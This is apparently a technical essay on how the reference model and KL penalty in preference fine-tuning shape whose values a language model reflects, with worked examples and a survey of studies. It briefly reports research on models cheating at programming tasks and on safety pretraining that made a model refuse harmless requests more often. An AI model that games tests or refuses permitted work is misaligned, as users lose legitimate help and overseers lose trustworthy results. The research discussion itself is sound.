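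Always giving W has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference model, compared with 0.56 for the policy that harms the minority. A KL limit of one nat would rule out always giving W, which both groups prefer to the status quo, and permit the policy that the minority would reject. Limiting divergence from the reference model's outputs is therefore a poor way to protect the benefits people get from it.

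Protecting every party lowers average utility here, from 0.69 under the penalised policy to 0.60 under the compromise. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also point out that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always picks the outcome that a single consistent ranking would put first, whereas adding up utilities does.

A bad starting point is a more serious problem. To show that a count of who prefers what leaves out too much, Peitler and Schlag compare two outcomes for five children. In one, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The example also shows what can go wrong with a veto. If the first outcome were the status quo, any one of the four could block the cure to keep a toy. Likewise, if a reference model gave Y only 5% of the time, the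 minority would be entitled to almost nothing.

The reference model is also unlikely to be anybody's disagreement point. If developers and users failed to agree on a new model, users would keep the previous release, switch to a competitor's model or go without an assistant. They wouldn't receive the reference model, which is an internal checkpoint.

### Defaults and vetoes

In veto bargaining, which the economists Romer and Rosenthal studied in 1978, one side makes a proposal and the other, the responder, either accepts it or keeps the status quo. The status quo matters because the responder can insist on it. How much this protects the responder depends on how good the status quo is, since a responder with a terrible status quo will accept almost anything.

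Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, examine what happens when the responder may be unable to judge the proposal. In their main example, the status quo is worth 0 to both sides. Each policy is worth a random amount x, averaging 1, to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder. A randomly drawn policy benefits both sides 86% of the time. But if the proposer picks its favourite from four policies, x averages 2.08 and the responder gets −0.08 on average, so a responder who can't tell the policies apart does better to refuse.

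Suppose instead that there are eight policies and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the one proposed. The proposer now offers a policy that is good for both sides about 84% of the time, but the responder accepts only 34% of proposals. If the proposer gave up control and the policy were picked at random, the proposer's average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03.

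Users offered a new model are in a similar position, because the developer chose it from many candidates and they can't inspect it properly. The KL penalty gives them no right to refuse it. The developer chooses the reference model, sets β and decides when to release the result. A developer who publicly committed to someone else's choice of reference model might gain some trust, for the same reason that the proposer gains by giving up control. That would be an argument for anchoring, but only if outsiders could check that the developer had kept the commitment.

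Some other collective rules use a default only when nobody has a preference. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) studies groups of at least three people choosing a level of some public good between 0 and 1, where each person either has a favourite level or doesn't care. If a rule can produce any level, and no person or pair can gain by misreporting their preferences, then it must have a fixed target and a default. The rule chooses the default only if nobody cares. It chooses the target when people's favourites lie on both sides of it, and the favourite closest to the target when they all lie on one side. With a target of 0.5, favourites of 0.3 and 0.9 leave the level at 0.5, while favourites of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 move it to 0.6.

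The reference model behaves like neither a default nor a target. When all answers earn the same reward, the policy stays at the reference model, as it would with a default. But the reference probabilities still affect the policy when people do care which answer they get. In the example with only X and Y, if everyone valued X and nobody valued Y, a policy at β = 1 would still give Y 27% of the time. And when people split 70% to 30%, a policy at β = 0.1 moves almost all the way to the majority's answer, whereas a target would still have applied.

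### Floors and consent

Developers who want to protect people from losing what they have could set a minimum utility for each group. In the example with the compromise answer, they could maximise average utility while requiring that neither group fall below the 0.51 it gets from the reference model. The best policy then gives W 85% of the time and X 15%. The majority gets 0.66, the minority gets 0.51 and the average is 0.615.

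To do this, developers need to know how much each group values each answer, which they can't learn from a reward model that gives every answer a single score. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) recommends keeping the differences between groups when fitting the reward, though its evidence comes from controlled data with groups fixed in advance. The floor also needs a starting point that is fair to both groups, and developers would have to defend that starting point on other grounds.

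People could also give the reference model authority by agreeing to it. If users knew how it tended to answer, could compare it with alternatives and could refuse it, their acceptance would be a reason to stay near it even where they later disagreed with particular answers. The agreement would have to come from the people who will use the model or be affected by it. Labellers who write examples for supervised fine-tuning follow a developer's instructions, and the people whose writing goes into pretraining wrote it for their own purposes, so neither group has consented on anyone else's behalf.

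## Whose preferences does the reference model carry?

Reference models learn from text such as forum posts, news articles and manuals. Most of the people who wrote it never knew they were helping to make a model. Nobody asked them how the finished model should behave, but their habits affect it through the reference model's probabilities. Developers also shape those probabilities when they collect and filter the text and add example answers for supervised fine-tuning, often with the help of other language models.

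### From web text to a reference model

In pretraining, people influence the model roughly in proportion to how much they write. Someone who posts every day affects the model's probabilities far more than someone who only reads, even if both care equally about how an assistant behaves.

The resulting mix can lean in ways that nobody planned. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples of English text from four open pretraining sets and used language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 6% of the sample from Dolma 3, the main pretraining set for the open model Olmo 3, leaned left or right. The four samples contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning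 ones, so the true ratios may be higher. Political documents were rarer in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1.

Developers also decide what to leave out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, so its output helped determine what the new models could learn. Their stricter filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of those terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining set.

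Fine-tuning on example answers can change a model's stances quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two popular sets of examples, both meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions. They asked the models 550 questions on contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. The other, Alpaca, is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

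Later training on comparisons hardly changed these stances. In the two standard datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in style, so the people or models choosing between them expressed almost no view on the issue. The reference model's stance persisted largely because the comparisons rarely favored a different one. When the researchers built comparisons between a supportive and an opposing answer to the same prompt, DPO changed the stances considerably. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty still left them almost unchanged, although a smaller β allowed more change.

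Something similar seems to be true of Gemini. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two released Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The released models scored much like those versions on tests of refusals, misaligned decisions and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers warn against assuming that other model families work the same way.

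When a language model writes the example answers, it can pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. The example answers used to train Olmo 3 came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* trained a pretrained Gemini model on different models' answers to 10,000 of Olmo's prompts. When the answers came from a finished Gemini model, the trained model often doubted that the year was really 2026, but with Olmo's original answers it mostly didn't. Removing the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date made almost no difference, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's got rid of the doubts. A developer who deletes the bad examples may therefore still pass on the behaviour.

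Tracing preferences back through such a chain soon leads to other companies. When OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, the people who compared answers were judging that model, not the models later trained on its answers. A model fine-tuned on WildChat, which includes GPT-3.5's answers, picks up some of those people's preferences. If it then serves as a reference model, those preferences weigh against the preferences of the people its own developers consult.

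### Love and freedom

The pretrained model also affects the reward, because a reward model is a retrained language model and can keep some of what it learned earlier. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested this on ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models.

Each reward model scored one-word answers to 54 versions of a simple question. Half asked for the best thing in the world, with wordings such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst. The answers came from lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "freedom", "success" and "ability". Another covers communion, or relationships with others, with words like "love", "family" and "friendship".

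When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, with group averages about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). However, Llama-based models favored agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring words in the whole vocabulary included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the top ten for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

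The same split appears before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to the listed words, in both their instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. In both versions, Llama ranked agency words higher, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing.

Christian and colleagues also compared the two families over their whole shared vocabulary, using the idea behind DPO that the log-ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward. Here, the log-ratio gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama through fine-tuning. It can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models. For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second to last, just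 above a formatting mark. In all 21 pairings of tuned models from the two families, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

Differences between published reward models could come from their training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a small tuned Llama model and a small tuned Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training.

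More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but in separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate it. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even more towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed greatly after other researchers had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those researchers had added a term to the training objective to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this may have helped to preserve the base model's leanings too, but they did not test the explanation.

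The results cover a narrow range of behaviour. The answers were single words, and a reward model's score for "Freedom" may be a poor guide to how it scores two careful paragraphs on a moral dilemma. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which is still short. The controlled experiments used only small models from three families, measured only agency and communion, and trained small sets of added weights instead of the full network. They also started from tuned models, so the training runs alone don't separate the effects of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The main evidence that the split begins in pretraining is that it already appears in the pretrained models' probabilities.

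### A route that doesn't depend on the penalty

Pretraining can therefore influence the finished model in two ways. The KL penalty favours answers that the reference model was already likely to give, and the reward model may score some answers higher because of the language model it started from. Christian and colleagues conclude that work on the penalty "addresses only half the problem".

Even without the penalty, the base model would still influence the reward. Suppose two developers collect the same comparisons and train without a penalty, one with a Llama-based reward model and the other with a Gemma-based one. If the first reward model scores "Freedom" highest and the second scores "Love" highest, the developers' trained models will answer the same question differently, even though the people surveyed had identical preferences.

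Weakening the penalty can even strengthen this influence, because a smaller β magnifies differences in reward. At β = 0.05, just 0.1 points of extra reward from the reward model's starting point multiplies an answer's odds by about seven. Collecting more comparisons can reduce the starting point's influence on the reward model, but not the weight of the reference model.

With DPO, the policy starts from the reference model's weights, and a limited set of comparisons can only partly change it. A method without a reference model still starts from a trained model. Bhatia and colleagues also tested SimPO, which has no reference model, and it moved the models' stances less than DPO did. They attribute this to a rule in SimPO that greatly weakens the training signal once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

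In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked the effect of the starting model through training. They borrowed a psychological experiment on politeness in which, for example, someone who has baked a cake asks how it tasted. A speaker who has privately rated the cake from one to five stars must choose one of eight replies, such as calling it amazing or not terrible. From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much weight the speaker puts on being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

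The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two sets of comparisons, using both DPO and reinforcement learning. The models put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic set that stresses truthfulness and following instructions, and more on the listener's feelings after training on a set of human judgements that stresses harmlessness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with every combination of data and method. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two models never converged.

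The study used only two starting models, both already tuned by their makers, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from pretraining. Each run also made only one pass through the data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the stages more directly and reaches a similar conclusion for cognitive biases, such as flaws in decision-making. It found that pretraining was their main cause and that random variation between training runs had a small effect.

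All of Murthy and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used ArmoRM, one of the six Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues examined. In those runs, Qwen and Llama ended with a similar estimate of how informative, as opposed to kind, the speaker wanted to seem. Under DPO, which doesn't use ArmoRM, Qwen moved almost all the way to the informative end, while Llama stayed more balanced. The shared reward model is one possible reason the two models ended closer together under reinforcement learning, though Murthy and colleagues did not test this.

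### Whose opinions do models resemble?

Researchers have tried to find out which groups of people a model's answers match. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) set an early pattern by giving models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of the US public. One of OpenAI's tuned models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, so it reproduced a group's dominant opinion but not the disagreement within the group.

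Newer models come closer to the spread of opinion, but the scores depend heavily on the model and the method. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports results for five tuned models on the same survey material, with an average match of 85.1 out of 100 for Americans aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for those over 65. Differences between regions were even smaller. But scores for the over-65s ranged from 62.1 for a small Olmo model to 92.1 for a Claude model, and a statistical correction to the Olmo model's answers raised its score to 76.9. Given this variation, the 2.4-point gap between age groups is weak evidence that models favor the opinions of younger people.

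A model's answers may not closely match those of people in any country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares models' answers for different countries with survey results on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, far from the human results. Averaging the writing of many cultures may not produce a compromise that any of them would accept.

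Most of these measurements concern tuned models, but Ceron and colleagues also tested pretrained ones. They took 239 political statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, varied the wording and instructions, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. The pretrained Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its later versions, though less firmly. For example, its answers supported more social welfare and environmental protection and opposed stricter migration policy. It had no clear stance on two of eight policy issues, and Pythia, an older pretrained model, had none on four.

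Ceron and colleagues then measured how closely the models' stances followed those in their training data. The average correlation was 0.88, but it is based on only eight policy issues, and the researchers caution that it doesn't establish cause. The stances in the four pretraining sets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a set it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Olmo's fine-tuning examples lean the same way as its pretraining text, so we can't tell from its later versions which would have more influence if the two disagreed. The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning examples can override pretraining, at least superficially, since two sets of examples gave the same pretrained model different stances.

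### Are these leanings preferences?

A person who prefers one policy to another will usually still prefer it if a survey lists the options in reverse order. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models often lack this consistency. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading tuned models, changing only the order of the options or the reply format (a number or words). The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries.

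A model's apparent preference can disappear when it has a neutral option. Earlier researchers had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues forced the model to choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another, it again appeared to rank countries. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it for every pair.

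People's survey answers also shift with the design of the questions, and Khan and colleagues accept that models may have stable leanings in some areas. The agency and communion results may well reflect such leanings, because they held up over 54 wordings and reversed when the question changed from the best thing to the worst, as one would expect of a real preference. Some of Christian and colleagues' other findings did not reverse. Gemma-based reward models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based ones did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. Llama-based models likewise ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based ones did for both questions. A reward model that scores a word higher in answer to opposite questions seems to favour the word rather than the value it names.

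The KL penalty uses the probability the reference model gives to an answer after a particular prompt, whether or not the model has preferences in any deeper sense. If the reference model leans one way under one wording and the other way under another, the direction in which the penalty pulls the policy depends on how the user phrases the question. This weakens the case for deferring to the reference model's values, since it may have no consistent ones, but it doesn't reduce the model's influence. Even a stable leaning shows only what is common in the training text, not what people endorse.

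### Choosing values by choosing data

If pretraining leaves lasting traces, developers could choose the text with those traces in mind. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote some web text for this purpose. They had a language model rate a sample of documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and trained classifiers to rate the rest. Another language model then rewrote harmful documents to explain the harm. For example, it turned a page about a souvenir postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism and says that everyone deserves kindness. It turned other pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, or into short moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

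Together with other measures, such as tagging harmful passages in the training text, this cut the share of attacks that got harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard tests of ability did not fall, but the model refused some harmless requests more often.

The original postcard page offered visitors a picture and a comment box, while the new version contains a moral view added by Maini and colleagues and the models they used. Most people would share that view. On questions where people disagree, though, the same method could teach a model the developer's position before anyone had compared two answers. A penalty for moving away from the reference model would then make it harder for the preferences of the people surveyed to change that position.

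How well such choices last depends on what developers are trying to change. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it, although they could use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A model can't easily recover facts it never saw, but values are more spread out through text. Google DeepMind had difficulty removing unwanted behaviour by deleting fine-tuning examples, which suggests that filtering may work less well for values. Ordinary quality filtering doesn't seem to change political leanings much either. Ceron and colleagues studied four pretraining sets that different groups had curated in different ways, and all four leaned in the same direction on all eight issues.

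Adding text may work better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing synthetic documents into the usual pretraining text made models better aligned from the start, with little loss of general ability, and that this benefit added to that of later training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) finds that a model like Maini and colleagues' keeps most of its safety through later fine-tuning but is less useful than a model made safe after pretraining. Building each new model this way would also be too expensive.

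Developers who can't afford to pretrain a model have to choose one from a handful of families, and they inherit any leanings it has. Christian and colleagues argue that developers should treat this as a choice of values as well as performance. Developers will often have to choose without seeing the training data. Ceron and colleagues studied three model families but could follow only Olmo 3 from its pretraining text to its final comparisons, because the other two did not have open data for every stage. For most models, the practical alternative is to test the pretrained version directly, with many wordings of each question, before using it as the starting point for both the reference model and the reward model.

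## How much does the reference model count against the people surveyed?

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a user who asks for a drink suggestion, to which the model can recommend coffee or tea. We can use this prompt to see how much of a reference model's leanings survive training. Suppose that 70% of the people surveyed prefer the coffee answer, the reference model recommends coffee only 20% of the time, and there are no other answers.

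The tilt multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(reward gap/β), so taking logarithms gives

log-odds in the policy = log-odds in the reference model + (reward gap) / β

The log-odds of coffee are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to tea's. In the reference model they are log(20/80), or −1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the log-odds of people's choices, here log(70/30), or 0.85. At β = 1 the policy's log-odds are the sum of these, −0.54, so it recommends coffee only 37% of the time even though most people preferred it.

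The reference model's log-odds always have a weight of one. At β = 0.5, the people's log-odds have a weight of two, and coffee rises to 58%. At β = 0.1, they have a weight of ten, and coffee rises above 99%.

### A rule for pooling opinions

Statisticians call this way of combining distributions a logarithmic opinion pool. A pooling rule turns several probability distributions, such as those of different forecasters, into one. The simplest rule averages the probabilities, while the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the logarithmic pool is appealing because log-odds measure the strength of Bayesian evidence, so the pool gives the belief of someone whose evidence was as strong as the forecasters' evidence on average.

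In standard logarithmic pooling, the weights sum to one and each represents the reliability of a source (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018, *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*). The weights in preference fine-tuning are 1 and 1/β, which always sum to more than one. This matters most when the sources agree. If the reference model, like the people surveyed, recommended coffee 70% of the time, a standard pool would stay at 70%, but the tilted policy would go to 84% at β = 1 and above 99.9% at β = 0.1.

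*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that when the weights sum to one, it makes no difference whether each forecaster updates on new evidence before pooling or the pool updates on it afterwards. This property also fails with weights of 1 and 1/β, which sum to more than one. Evidence that both sources had already taken into account would count 1 + 1/β times, or eleven times at β = 0.1.

Building the tilted policy in two steps separates these effects. The first step forms a standard pool in which the reference model has a weight of β/(1 + β) and the people surveyed have the rest. The second step sharpens the pool by multiplying its log-odds by 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, the reference model has 9% of the weight, and the standard pool recommends coffee 66% of the time, close to the 70% of people who prefer it. Multiplying the log-odds by eleven then raises 66% to more than 99%. Lowering β therefore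 reduces the reference model's share of the weight but also exaggerates whatever preference the pool has.

The exaggeration comes from the reward term. *Information from coincidences* (2026) gives a known result about the standard pool, which is that it minimises the weighted sum of KL divergences to its sources. If we treat people's shares as a distribution, the objective of preference fine-tuning is close to such a sum:

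expected reward − β × KL(π, ref) = −KL(π, people) − β × KL(π, ref) − entropy(π) + constant

Entropy, the average of −log π(y), is higher when the policy's answers are more varied. Without the entropy term, the best policy would be the standard pool. The usual objective therefore penalises variety, even though nobody added a term for that purpose.

### When a low probability is almost a veto

Log-odds have no lower limit, so one very small probability can dominate a logarithmic pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of pooling forecasts of 0.1% and 50%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is about 3%, whereas averaging the probabilities would give about 25%. A small probability from the reference model has even more influence on the tilted policy. If people split evenly between two answers and the reference model gives one of them 0.1%, the tilted policy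 also gives it 0.1% for every β.

A low probability under the reference model doesn't quite rule an option out. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the best policy. How much probability an option gets depends on β, as with the rare answer D in the earlier example. If the reference model recommends coffee one time in a million but 99% of people prefer it, the policy recommends it about one time in 10,000 at β = 1 and almost every time at β = 0.1.

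Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the trained model almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences. They show that this happens when the reference model gives two answers extremely unequal probabilities, and they looked for such inequality in two older open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and calculated each answer's share of the total probability the reference model gave the pair. These shares were very often close to 0 or 1, while the shares implied by the reward model were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since longer answers usually have lower probabilities.

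The reference model can override a majority as easily as a minority. If the reference model recommended coffee only 1% of the time, the policy at β = 1 would recommend coffee 2.3% of the time, even though 70% of people prefer it.

However, the experiment provides little evidence of how lopsided a reference model's opinions are. A model could recommend coffee and tea equally often and still give one particular text about coffee a far lower probability than a shorter text about tea. Measuring its opinion requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that recommend each drink, or sampling many answers and counting how many recommend each.

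### No single β matches people's shares

Xiao and colleagues argue that a model should give each answer as often as people would choose it, an aim they call preference matching. For more than two answers, they use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. In this model, the share of people who choose answer y is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers.

Even a perfect reward model doesn't achieve this aim under the KL penalty. At β = 1, the policy's shares for two answers come from multiplying the reference model's share for each answer by people's share, then normalising. For coffee the product is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and for tea it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so coffee gets 0.14/0.38, or 37%. At other values of β, dividing the reward by β changes people's shares before the multiplication. The policy is sure to match people's shares only if β = 1 and the reference model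 gives all the answers equal probability.

The table shows how often the policy recommends coffee when 70% of people prefer it.

| Coffee in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β that gives 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 58% | over 99% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | over 99% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | over 99% | none |

When the reference model recommends coffee 80% of the time, which is already too often, no positive β brings the policy's rate down to 70%. Since people prefer coffee, the reward can only push the rate above 80%, and a very large β only brings it back towards 80%.

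The right β also depends on how strongly people prefer one answer. With the reference model at 20%, it is 0.13 if 55% of people prefer coffee and 0.61 if 90% do. A training run normally uses the same β for every prompt, so it can't match people's shares on all of them. A β of 0.38 is right for the first row of the table but gives 90% in the second and 97% in the third.

At the small values of β in common use, the policy would match people's preferences only by a remarkable coincidence. At β = 0.05, it recommends coffee 70% of the time only if the reference model makes tea about ten million times as probable as coffee. If tea is a million times as probable, the policy recommends coffee 96% of the time, and if tea is a hundred million times as probable, it recommends coffee 19% of the time. Differences in probability this large are common between two long texts, but nothing makes them match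 people's preferences.

### Would another divergence help?

Xiao and colleagues show that the problem remains if developers replace the KL divergence with another f-divergence, such as the chi-squared divergence. The best policy still multiplies each reference probability by some function of the reward, but that function is exponential, as in the Plackett–Luce model, only under the KL penalty. With other f-divergences, the policy therefore fails to match people's shares even when β = 1 and the reference model gives every answer equal probability.

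One alternative is the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give its best policy as

π(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the drink example with the reference model at 20%, this gives coffee 40% at β = 1 and 91% at β = 0.1. With an evenly split reference model and β = 1, it gives 68%. The forward penalty therefore exaggerates preferences less when β is small, but the reference model still pulls the policy away from people's shares.

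The evidence on whether it preserves variety is mixed. It did in *The Choice of Divergence*, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) concludes that none of the usual KL penalty, the forward KL penalty and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of both) reliably preserves several strategies. It finds that large rewards can easily overwhelm the forward and Jensen–Shannon penalties.

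### Training without the reference model

Xiao and colleagues then work out which penalty or bonus would make the policy match people's shares. Suppose that training maximises the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is an unknown function of the probability the policy gives to an answer. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the quantity

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) × R′(π(y))

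must be the same for every answer, where R′ is the derivative of R. If the policy matches people's shares, r(y) is log π(y) plus a constant. The two terms with R must then add up to −log π(y) plus a constant, and solving that equation gives R = −log π(y), apart from terms that don't affect which policy is best.

The average of this R is the policy's entropy. Adding it cancels the hidden penalty on variety, and leaving out the KL penalty removes the reference model's influence. The policy is then trained only to stay close to people's shares. The weight on entropy must be exactly one, so developers have nothing to tune.

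When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, it stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity was 2,343, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 7 corresponds to a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48 under the KL penalty.

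The failure occurs because rewarding entropy amounts to using a uniform reference model with β = 1, which favours gibberish because most strings are gibberish. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. If one string in 10⁵⁰ made sense, sensible answers would need rewards about 115 points higher than gibberish to make up half of the output. A reward model trained on ordinary answers has not learned to score gibberish that low.

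To fix this, Xiao and colleagues bring the reference model back in a smaller role. They count an answer as natural language if the reference model gives it a probability of at least some threshold α. Those answers get the entropy bonus, and the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 applies only to answers below the threshold. In the drink example, if both answers are above the threshold, the policy recommends coffee 70% of the time whether the reference model gave it 20% or 80%. The reference model mostly separates language from gibberish and doesn't otherwise affect how the policy chooses among natural answers.

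The threshold is fairly crude, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. With α at 0.1, an answer just above it gets about ten times the weight of an equally good answer just below it. They tested thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, but a hundred-token answer is unlikely to have a probability that high. The thresholds therefore presumably apply to individual tokens, in which case the guarantee for whole answers holds only approximately.

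They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences within pairs of answers and the reward model's. The repaired method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 nats on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These models, from 2023 and 2022, are small by present standards. The remaining gap is large. A model that always chose an answer to which the reward model gave a 21% share would have a divergence of 1.57.

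In the Llama comparison, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is puzzling because the method is supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on answers that the reference model already made likely. The experiment compares the policy only with the reward model, so it doesn't show whether real people's preferences were better represented.

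### Losing variety among good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same log-odds formula to explain why trained models so often settle on one kind of answer. A small β exaggerates differences in reward. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher, training with β = 0.001 makes that answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model at any β, so a correct answer that was rare to begin with stays rare compared with others that earn the same reward.

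They tested the second case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for each. Across a range of β values, every run with the usual penalty except one ended up producing only a single number. In most of those runs, that number was 1, which the model had favoured before training.

The formula alone may not explain such a complete collapse, because it implies only that the original odds should stay the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* analyses a simplified training process with no reference model and finds that the correct answer that starts out most probable eventually ends up with all the probability, although splitting the probability among correct answers would earn the same reward. In that case, the training process causes the collapse, regardless of which policy the objective ranks highest.

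Another explanation for collapse is that a network may be unable to represent the best policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training then has to trade closeness to the base model against the share of correct answers. At a small β such as 0.001, one extra percentage point of correct answers offsets 10 nats of divergence, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer can beat a varied policy that is right 99% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts if developers tune it carefully.

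GX-Chen and colleagues address this by changing the rewards. For every answer above a quality threshold, they add just enough reward to cancel the reference model's preference for more common good answers, so that all good answers have equal probability under the best policy. With this change, many runs of the number experiment produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The benefit was smaller on open-ended creative questions, where the average number of distinct answers was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after standard methods, and 4.1 to 4.6 with the new rewards.

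But preserving variety is a different aim from representing people. If coffee and tea both count as good answers, this method recommends each half the time, even though 70% of people prefer coffee.

### What happens when several models pool their references

The reference model's weight in the pool also depends on the model staying fixed. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, considers agents that each train a model on their own preference data. In each round, an agent's reference is a logarithmic pool of the current models of the agents it observes, which may include itself. The agent then updates its model to increase its own reward minus the usual KL penalty for moving away from that pool.

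If the rewards stay fixed and influence can travel from every agent to every other, all the models converge on the answer that maximises

sum over agents of (influence / β) × reward

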